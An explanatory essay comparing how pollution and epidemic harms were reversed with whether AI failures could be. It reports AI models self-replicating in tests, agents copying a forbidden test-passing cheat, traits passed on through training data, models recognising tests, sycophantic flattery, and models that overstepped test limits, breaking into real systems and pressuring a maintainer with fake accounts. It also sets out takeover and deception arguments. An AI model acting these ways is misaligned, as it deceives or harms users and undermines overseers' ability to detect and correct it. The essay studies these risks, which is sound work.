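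They calculated that CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 75 to 150 years. In 1975, balloons brought back air from the stratosphere, and the amounts of CFC-11 at each height closely matched the prediction. Two decades after the calculation, researchers compared how much of each gas industry had released with how much remained in the air, and estimated lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

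Some of the early publicity was accidental too. Crutzen received an advance copy of their paper and mentioned it briefly in a lecture at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, unaware that journalists were present. An article in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* soon drew international attention, and representatives of the German chemical company Hoechst visited him.

Someone else would probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss within a few years. Plans for fleets of supersonic aircraft had already led scientists to study how exhaust gases destroy ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone independently found the chlorine cycle in 1973 while considering volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Lovelock's measurements would have been harder to replace, because Rowland's research started from them.

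Even a short delay could have mattered. From 1974 to 1987, companies reported making roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. If production had grown by 3% a year from its 1974 level, they would have made about 13 million. The warning was not the only cause of the difference, since recessions also reduced demand. But it led the United States to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

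Crutzen thought the Antarctic ozone hole might have been discovered much later if Farman and his British colleagues had given up their measurements there, and that a hole could then have developed in the far north as well. The delay might have been shorter than he feared, because a NASA satellite was already mapping ozone over the whole region. Its data quickly confirmed the British results.

By good luck, the most severe ozone loss occurred over Antarctica, which has almost no permanent inhabitants. Governments learned of the danger while ozone over most of the world's cities was still only a few per cent below normal.

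## What changes when the harmful thing can copy itself?

Once factories stop releasing a pollutant, its total amount cannot grow, but a virus or a computer worm can keep spreading from the copies that already exist. Either declines only if copies are removed faster than they are made. Smallpox met that condition and has disappeared, but the computer worm Conficker kept nearly a million machines infected for six years. Researchers have seen AI models copy themselves in simplified tests, and have seen cheating spread from one model to another.

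### Adding copying to the one-box model

Let N be the number of copies, E the number that arrive each day from the source, and 1/τ the share removed each day, as before. If each existing copy also produces new ones at a rate r, the one-box model becomes

dN/dt = E + (r − 1/τ)N

When the source stops, E is zero and the solution is

N(t) = N₀e^((r − 1/τ)t)

The sign of r − 1/τ decides whether the harm reverses. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies on the day the source stops.

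| Copying per day | Removal per day | After the source stops | Copies left after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Doubles every 14 days | 16,400 |
| 10% | 10% | Stays level | 1,000 |
| 10% | 15% | Halves every 14 days | 61 |
| None | 5% | Halves every 14 days | 61 |

The last row shows an ordinary pollutant. If the harmful thing copies itself at a rate of 10% a day, people must remove three times as large a share of it each day to get the same decline.

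A copy that faces a 5% risk of removal each day lasts 20 days on average. If it copies itself at a rate of 10% a day, it makes an average of two more copies in that time. If the risk of removal rises to 15%, it lasts less than a week on average and makes only two-thirds of a copy. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. It equals the copying rate, r, times the average lifetime, τ, and an outbreak shrinks when it is below one.

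Copying also makes a partial cleanup less secure. Once people remove 99% of a pollutant whose source has stopped, the remaining 1% stays level or shrinks. But something that grows by 5% a day will return to its old level in about three months if people remove 99% of it and then stop removing it.

The equation holds only while new hosts are plentiful. As fewer people or machines remain to infect, r falls and growth eventually levels off, though often only after most of the damage is done.

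### Smallpox

A harm that copies itself can still be reversed. Smallpox had no factory to close, because every case came from an earlier one, but health workers eradicated it by driving its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below one.

Vaccination slows a virus's spread by leaving it fewer people to infect. If each patient would infect five others in an unprotected population, protecting more than four-fifths of people brings that number below one on average. Isolating patients shortens the time in which they can infect anyone, which has the same effect as removing the virus faster.

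D.A. Henderson, who led the global smallpox campaign that began in 1967, recalled in Healio (2013) that many countries had already eliminated the disease through vaccination alone. Early in the campaign, William Foege and local staff in eastern Nigeria found that smallpox was much less contagious than many people believed, so limited measures around each outbreak could stop it quickly. Some of Henderson's colleagues concluded that mass vaccination should end and all the money should go to finding and containing outbreaks, but he disagreed. The two methods support each other, because outbreaks are easier to contain when more people are immune.

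By 1973 smallpox remained in five countries, according to the Center for Global Development. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Two more people caught it in 1978 in Birmingham, England, where a laboratory kept the virus.

Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication. It infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and it usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact. Health workers also had an effective vaccine. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared, or that also lived in animals, would have been much harder to eradicate.

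Whether something can copy itself is a poor test of whether its harm can reverse, because some things that cannot copy themselves are also very hard to get rid of, such as the trifluoroacetic acid that some newer refrigerants leave in water and the lead in city soil. After the source stops, the amount left falls if removal is faster than copying, and the larger the gap, the faster it falls. A pollutant that cannot copy itself has a copying rate of zero, so the amount falls as long as something removes it.

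### Two computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on 2 November 1988, when the Internet connected about 60,000 computers. He released it only once, so nearly all the infections came from the worm copying itself.

The first reports of the worm came at 9 pm Eastern time, and by early the next morning it had infected thousands of computers, according to the US Congress's auditor (GAO, 1989). The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is poorly supported. It reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

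Many sites disconnected their computers, which stopped the worm from copying itself but also made it harder to share repairs. Researchers identified the software flaws within a day, and programmers at Berkeley had published fixes by late 3 November. Most sites were clear by the following evening. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks.

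Conficker, which attacked computers running Windows, took far longer to clear.

| Date | State of the Conficker worm |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | First detected, soon after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw |
| January 2009 | A third of all machines still lack the patch |
| Second half of 2009 | About 6 million machines infected |
| Around the end of 2010 | Infections peak in most countries |
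| September 2014 | Nearly a million machines still infected |

The count for 2009 comes from Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown*, and the other entries come from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers blocked most of the internet addresses from which the Conficker worm's operators sent instructions. The operators lost control of most infected machines and later abandoned them. But the worm could spread without instructions, and infections did not begin to fall for almost two years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* suggests that the worm had by then run out of vulnerable machines.

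In the median country, infections then fell by 37% a year, which halves them about every 18 months. At that rate, 6 million infections at the end of 2010 would become about 1 million by September 2014, close to the actual number. The 37% is a net rate, because some machines caught the worm again after being cleaned. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, wrote a "vaccination" tool to prevent reinfection.

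Patching was not enough to stop Conficker, because the worm could also spread through weak or stolen passwords. By 2012, it reached 88% of the infected machines running Windows XP this way, and all of those running newer home versions, according to Microsoft figures in Dark Reading. The worm also turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs, which slowed its removal.

Several governments and internet industries had set up centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections fell no faster in countries with such centres. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it had lost its operators and seemed harmless. Ignoring it would have been risky, because about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also had Conficker.

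Both worms spread quickly, but the Morris worm mostly infected research centres, where experts could repair the machines. Conficker infected millions of home computers, so removing it depended on very many owners, as with London's coal fires. Blocking the operators' instructions to the infected computers was much easier. This left the infections in place but prevented most of the harm the operators could have done.

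### Copying by people, by models and of behaviour

AI can multiply in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of removal.

| What happens | What multiplies | What removal requires |
|---|---|---|
| People copy a model | Files containing its trained parameters | Getting everyone who has the files to delete them |
| A model copies itself | Running copies on computers it has gained access to | Finding and cleaning those computers, and closing the way in |
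| Behaviour spreads between models | A habit or preference, with no new copies of the model | Ending the conversation, clearing stored notes or retraining |

People already copy open-weight models, which anyone can download, and developers cannot recall those copies. This copying depends on people wanting the model, so r would fall if they stopped using it. The other two kinds of copying could continue without anyone intending them to.

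### Can models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test models on skills they would need to replicate. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that the improvement was in controlled, simplified settings. At the end of 2025, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

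*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and newer results are stronger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research, reports that copies made further working copies in a test network. Success rates rose from 6% or less for two leading models of 2025 to 33% for a newer one.

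The most recent evaluation, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reports that some models can complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Smaller models can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If they kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to complete the whole process by the end of 2026. The tests left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026), so passing them does not show that a model could spread across real networks.

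Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If it doubled every five days when nobody was removing it, it would be copying itself at about 14% a day, and people would have to remove more than 14% of the copies daily to reduce their number. Conficker declined by only about 0.13% a day. People were removing it faster than that, because reinfections offset some of the removals, but probably nowhere near 14% a day. The response to the Morris worm would have been fast enough.

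Defenders could also lower r by repairing vulnerable machines in advance. This might be harder than with an ordinary worm, because an AI model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A behaviour can spread among AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) without any model copying itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. The table gives results for the model that Vaid tested most.

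| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 that worked alone, 30 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the equation, such cheating is a source that can start new outbreaks.

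Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later, or by about 40% a round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. This comparison was not randomised, so part of the gap may have other causes. The experiments that changed only the team record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

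When honest agents gave warnings, cheating spread more slowly and reached only 12% in the networks. Warnings worked less well once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, and 82% then still cheated after a warning. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The habit was easy to remove because the models' parameters never changed. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models this kind of spread as an epidemic and counts resetting a session as a form of recovery.

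Stored notes can make a behaviour last longer. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that agents would pass to one another and write into their memory files, where they could outlast a conversation. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Three models adopted an ideology of AI dominance, while three others resisted it. A brief warning in an agent's instructions almost completely protected it, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

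### Traits passed on through training data

Behaviour is harder to remove once training has built it into a model's parameters, because it then appears in every conversation and every copy. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training can build in a behaviour through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also tended to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning and found that it could also pass on harmful tendencies.

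*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the result for preferences. In the most extreme case, a student named a particular politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The effect was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves, and one of the three models tested hardly showed it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all of its eight new tasks, using one model.

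Unwanted traits are hard to detect from the numbers alone. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance. Developers may therefore have to test the student for these traits, which is difficult if they don't know what to look for.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The two newer studies that found the effect both used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect occurs without it. Many of the original experiments used OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public.

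Even if the effect is general, a trait passes on only when someone trains a new model on data generated by a model that has the trait. In the reproduction, the student models also started from the same base model as their teachers. Developers could therefore interrupt this kind of copying by choosing different training data or a different base model, but students they have already trained would keep the trait until someone retrained or withdrew them.

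## Could AI failures be reversed in the same way?

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, undid a widespread AI failure in about four days, far faster than governments ended any of the pollution harms. It controlled every copy of the faulty model and could restore an earlier version. An AI system that resisted attempts to stop it would be much harder to deal with, and the claim that advanced AI allows only one try is about such systems.

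### The first critical try

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". By this he means the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He would accept a powerful, useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

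Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this kind of failure. Developers therefore have to train and test weaker systems and rely on the lessons applying to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems not to appear in weaker systems at all, and others to come back after an early fix. A careful developer can't avoid the danger by stopping at a safe level, because others will go further. He guesses that two years after one actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it.

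A simple calculation shows how much depends on being able to try again. Suppose that a method of alignment has a 60% chance of working each time. If engineers survive their failures and can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

If the first failure is final, the chance of success stays at 60%. If five developers must each succeed separately, the chance that all of them do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This is too low if developers can copy a method that has already worked, but copying helps only if the first developer succeeds.

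Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. People had nearly both with leaded gasoline, which drivers used from 1922 to 2021. Governments could have corrected the mistake at any point in those 99 years.

### How the argument uses leaded gasoline

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, developed the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use leaded gasoline as a warning about people's behaviour. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes them listing it with the Chornobyl nuclear accident among catastrophic risks that people "minimised and ignored". They also describe how Thomas Midgley took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting the additive as safe, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in India's World.

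Leaded gasoline is good evidence that companies and governments may dismiss a danger from AI. Many experts warned about the likely health effects at a one-day hearing in 1925, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Even after ignoring the warning for half a century, though, society could still act on it. The example therefore doesn't show that the resulting AI failure would be irreversible, and that claim needs support from arguments about AI itself.

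Shariatmadari replies that many predicted catastrophes never happened, including the Y2K computer bug and the famine Thomas Malthus expected from population growth. He adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but accepts that someone with that record can still be right. Y2K doesn't clearly support either side, because programmers spent years repairing the software beforehand.

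### How long a faulty model stays in use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and finished about a day after that. It announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that people were again using an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so users had no copies of the faulty update to replace. The rollback could not undo any harm the flattery had already caused.

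Removing the whole model took longer, because users objected, not because the software was hard to switch off. OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. This version of GPT-4o did not have the April update, but many users had grown attached to its warm manner, and they protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

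No company can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because other organisations can host and modify their own copies, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. No natural process removes these copies, so their removal rate in the one-box model is close to zero, like that of trifluoroacetic acid.

The damage can still shrink while the number of copies of a model stays the same. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once programmers have repaired the flaws it can find. This is like covering contaminated soil, which leaves the lead in place but keeps children away from it. This kind of protection works better for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in a week, than for biological weapons, where a defence may require a new vaccine.

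### Few developers, with others close behind

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and the supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. This is about as concentrated as tetraethyllead production was.

Concentration is less useful if others soon catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model's release date with the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

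| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since its release. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open-weight models are probably further behind the companies' best internal systems.

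A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download a similar model. DuPont and its rivals had much longer, because developed countries still made nearly all the world's CFCs decades after the patents expired.

Running a large model is harder than copying one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Krywko reports. Governments that controlled the supply of chips could still limit how many copies of a published model ran at once, but they could do little about an attacker who needed only a few. Governments have so far not restricted the weights themselves. American officials debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*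 (2026).

### What could replace a general-purpose model?

Replacing a faulty model with the previous version usually sacrifices the least capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, and three months earlier Fable 5.1 had reached at least 337. Going back one version would lower the score by less than 9%, although points on an index are only a rough guide to usefulness. If the fault came from a training method that every recent model shared, developers would have to go back much further, to models that cannot do much of the work people now give them.

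Chemists could replace CFCs with less harmful gases that still cooled refrigerators. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can separate AI's useful abilities from its dangerous ones in this way. His example is that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Likewise, a model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers.

Developers can block some uses of a model without removing its ability to do them. Anthropic, for instance, releases its models with safeguards against hacking but switches those safeguards off for cybersecurity tests, which shows that the models still have the skill. Users of an open-weight model can remove such safeguards themselves.

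Stopping would also cost producers much more than it did for CFCs, which made up about 2% of DuPont's sales. AI models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a company has more influence over the rest of the industry if it stays at the front.

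In 1986, DuPont worried that American rules alone would favour its European rivals. A treaty covering all of them removed that worry. No such treaty covers AI, so a developer that replaces its best model with a weaker one may lose its customers to a competitor.

### Can anyone measure the problem?

A few remote stations can track the world's CFC-11 because winds mix the air. Nothing spreads AI failures evenly in this way, so someone has to find the bad cases among a huge number of ordinary ones and know what to look for. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI later explained that no test before release had measured sycophancy.

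Anthropic took much longer to notice a more serious failure. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models that the company had told were in a simulation broke into real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three such incidents in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

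The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, which is longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up. If the cause had been a dangerous new ability, people could have been downloading open-weight models with the same ability before Anthropic knew about it.

Outside reviewers have doubts about detection too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, which becomes less reassuring as the models improve. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

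Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In March, METR (2026) raised this possibility as a weakness in the alignment tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Measurements of CFC-11 don't have this problem, because the gas decays at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it.

Chemical companies reported their CFC production, and scientists could check the totals against the atmosphere without asking permission. AI evaluators, however, depend on AI companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's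 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Three kinds of failure

The same feature can help with one kind of AI failure and be useless against another.

| | Faulty product | Misuse by people | System that acts against being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
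| Persistence | Days, if the developer runs it | Indefinite, if the weights are public | Unknown, and could grow with capability |
| Few producers | Helps a great deal | Helps until similar weights are public | Helps until others catch up |
| Substitutes | The previous version | Attackers have no reason to switch | Weaker or narrower models |
| Measurement | Users complain quickly | Attacks often leave evidence | Tests may be misleading |

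Harm from a faulty AI product that its developer hosts is easier to reverse than any of the pollution harms. Misuse is harder to reverse, partly because a substitute does not help. Refrigerator owners accepted any gas that kept food cold, but an attacker wants the harmful ability itself. Misuse is more like lead in soil, which remains there, so people have to reduce the damage in other ways.

The pollution cases offer the least guidance about an AI system that resists being stopped. In those cases, the resistance came from companies. CFC makers lobbied against regulation and demanded more proof, and the lead industry paid for decades of reassuring research. A capable AI system that was causing harm and had goals of its own might do similar things itself, and might also copy itself to other computers.

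Some behaviour in tests points in this direction. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. This is good evidence that a model will sometimes overstep its limits to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would resist being shut down, because nobody was trying to shut this one down.

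Whether people could recover from such a system depends mostly on timing. They can reverse a harm only if

time to notice it + time to stop the source < time until the damage is permanent

Countries had decades to protect the ozone layer. The main industrial countries stopped making CFCs 22 years after Rowland and Molina's warning, and in the simulation with no limits on CFCs, the ozone over the tropics did not collapse until the 2050s. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently capable AI would leave no time to respond. He describes the system preparing in secret, then everyone on Earth dying "within the same second".

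Many researchers who take the danger seriously disagree with him about speed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, points out that even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme forecast, has several competing AIs becoming more capable and more power-seeking over years. People would have many chances to catch them misbehaving.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. It concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either kind of threat if the misalignment were known or limited to certain situations. If a model were misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing, the report considers prevention only "somewhat likely".

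### Could smaller failures teach enough?

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that some failures would be irrecoverable, so developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can learn a good deal beforehand, because researchers can create small versions of alignment failures, test remedies, and improve them by trial and error. He also expects AI systems to help with that research before they are capable of taking over. He worries more that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build a dangerous system.

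Events since then partly support him. Researchers have been able to study sycophancy, cheating on tests and unauthorised hacking in models that could not cause an irrecoverable disaster. Yudkowsky accepts in his list that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two men disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler describes the difficulty as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

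Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many problems would be left. One of them is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will appear only after it does. The estimate is a guess, and other researchers could reasonably place deception much later in the order. But Yudkowsky does identify a weakness in Christiano's approach, which depends on reliable test results. Models that recognise tests are a problem for that approach even if they don't plan to deceive anyone.

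The deliberate acidification of Lake 223 in Ontario is a useful comparison. The experiment was sound, and researchers learned a lot from it about which species acid kills and which return. But it left the surrounding soil unharmed, so it could not show that the loss of calcium from soil was a main reason lakes damaged by real acid rain recovered so slowly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case against the one-try view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of a technology from its diffusion, the slow process by which organisations learn to use it. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice and correct failures.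 They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically gives a system power over the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures and recover quickly, including from failures that nobody has predicted. Better defences against hacking, for example, help against human attackers as well as AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a fault or a break-in at one could then affect everyone. If they are right, concentration could make AI failures worse, even though having few producers made CFCs easier to control.

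Their argument is strong for faulty products and much misuse. London's smogs killed thousands of people, but the city survived and replaced its grates. Slow adoption gives less protection against failures that happen before a product reaches anyone, such as Claude's break-ins, which all took place during testing. A developer can also give a new model wide access to its own systems long before a hospital or a bank would consider using it.

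Resilience also requires that enough people and institutions survive to make the repairs. The dispute is over whether AI could destroy them quickly, and no pollution harm on record has done anything similar.

### A Montreal Protocol for AI?

Campaigners for a pause in AI development sometimes cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It limited the production of CFCs, and an AI treaty could similarly limit advanced chips or the data centres that house them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose trade rules much like the Protocol's. An international body would certify each country's oversight of AI. Certified countries could then refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling chips to those countries.

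Trager and colleagues took their models from aviation, shipping and finance, but the incentive to join is the same as with CFCs. As in 1987, that incentive would work only if the countries with the largest producers were members, which for AI means at least the United States and China.

Other parts of the Protocol would be harder to copy. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage every year, so negotiators could give it a fixed weight. Chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If improvements doubled what developers could do with a given amount of computing each year, a treaty that aimed to hold capability steady would have to cut its limit to

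1/2⁵ ≈ 3%

of the starting level within five years. No air sample would reveal a secret training run, either, although large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

Compensating AI companies for a halt would also cost far more than compensating CFC producers did. The Multilateral Fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five countries. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz relays, Anthropic alone has made deals for about $500 billion of computing, about 1,800 times as much. DuPont could expect to sell its customers a more profitable substitute for CFCs. An AI company has no equivalent product to sell during a halt, though it might welcome rules that held back its competitors.

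The Protocol's gradual approach suits some AI failures better than others. Governments first agreed to halve CFC production and then, as the evidence improved, to end it. They could similarly tighten rules on faulty products or misuse after each incident. But if nobody could correct a failure, governments might have no chance to tighten the rules afterward.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want something much stricter, a treaty to halt AI development worldwide, with inspectors monitoring clusters of AI chips as they now monitor nuclear facilities, India's World reports. They acknowledge that this sounds extreme. A slower treaty would be a poor substitute if they are right about the first critical try. However, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a halt would give up large benefits to prevent an unlikely disaster.

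### Why four recoveries cannot give a success rate

The four harms were chosen because they receded, so they can't show how often harms recede in general, and studying only them can make whatever they have in common seem more important than it is.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 pollution harms receded, and that 8 of those 10 came from few producers. Having few producers then looks close to a guarantee. But if 40 of the 90 harms that persisted also came from few producers, the chance of recovery with few producers is

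8 / (8 + 40) ≈ 17%

The chance of recovery with many producers is 2 out of 52, or about 4%. Recovery would be about four times as likely with few producers, but most such harms would still persist. Someone who studied only the ten recoveries could not work out either figure.

Harms that persisted despite having the features that helped reverse others are therefore especially informative. One example is HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant factories. Few plants produce it, scientists can measure it, and a treaty requires its destruction, yet about 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year remain unexplained.

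Even a complete list of past harms would omit any disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. People would find no extinctions in their history whether the risk had been high or low, so near misses can be better evidence of the risk. Crutzen described one in his account of what bromine might have done to the ozone layer, although his example depends on a choice that no company is known to have considered.

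Yudkowsky and Soares select their cases too, by choosing warnings that people ignored and that proved correct. A fairer test would start with every serious warning experts gave about a new technology before anyone knew the outcome, then count how many of the harms appeared and how many of those were later reversed. The list would include leaded gasoline in 1925 and CFCs in 1974, but also the Y2K bug and the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky expected to destroy the world by 2010.
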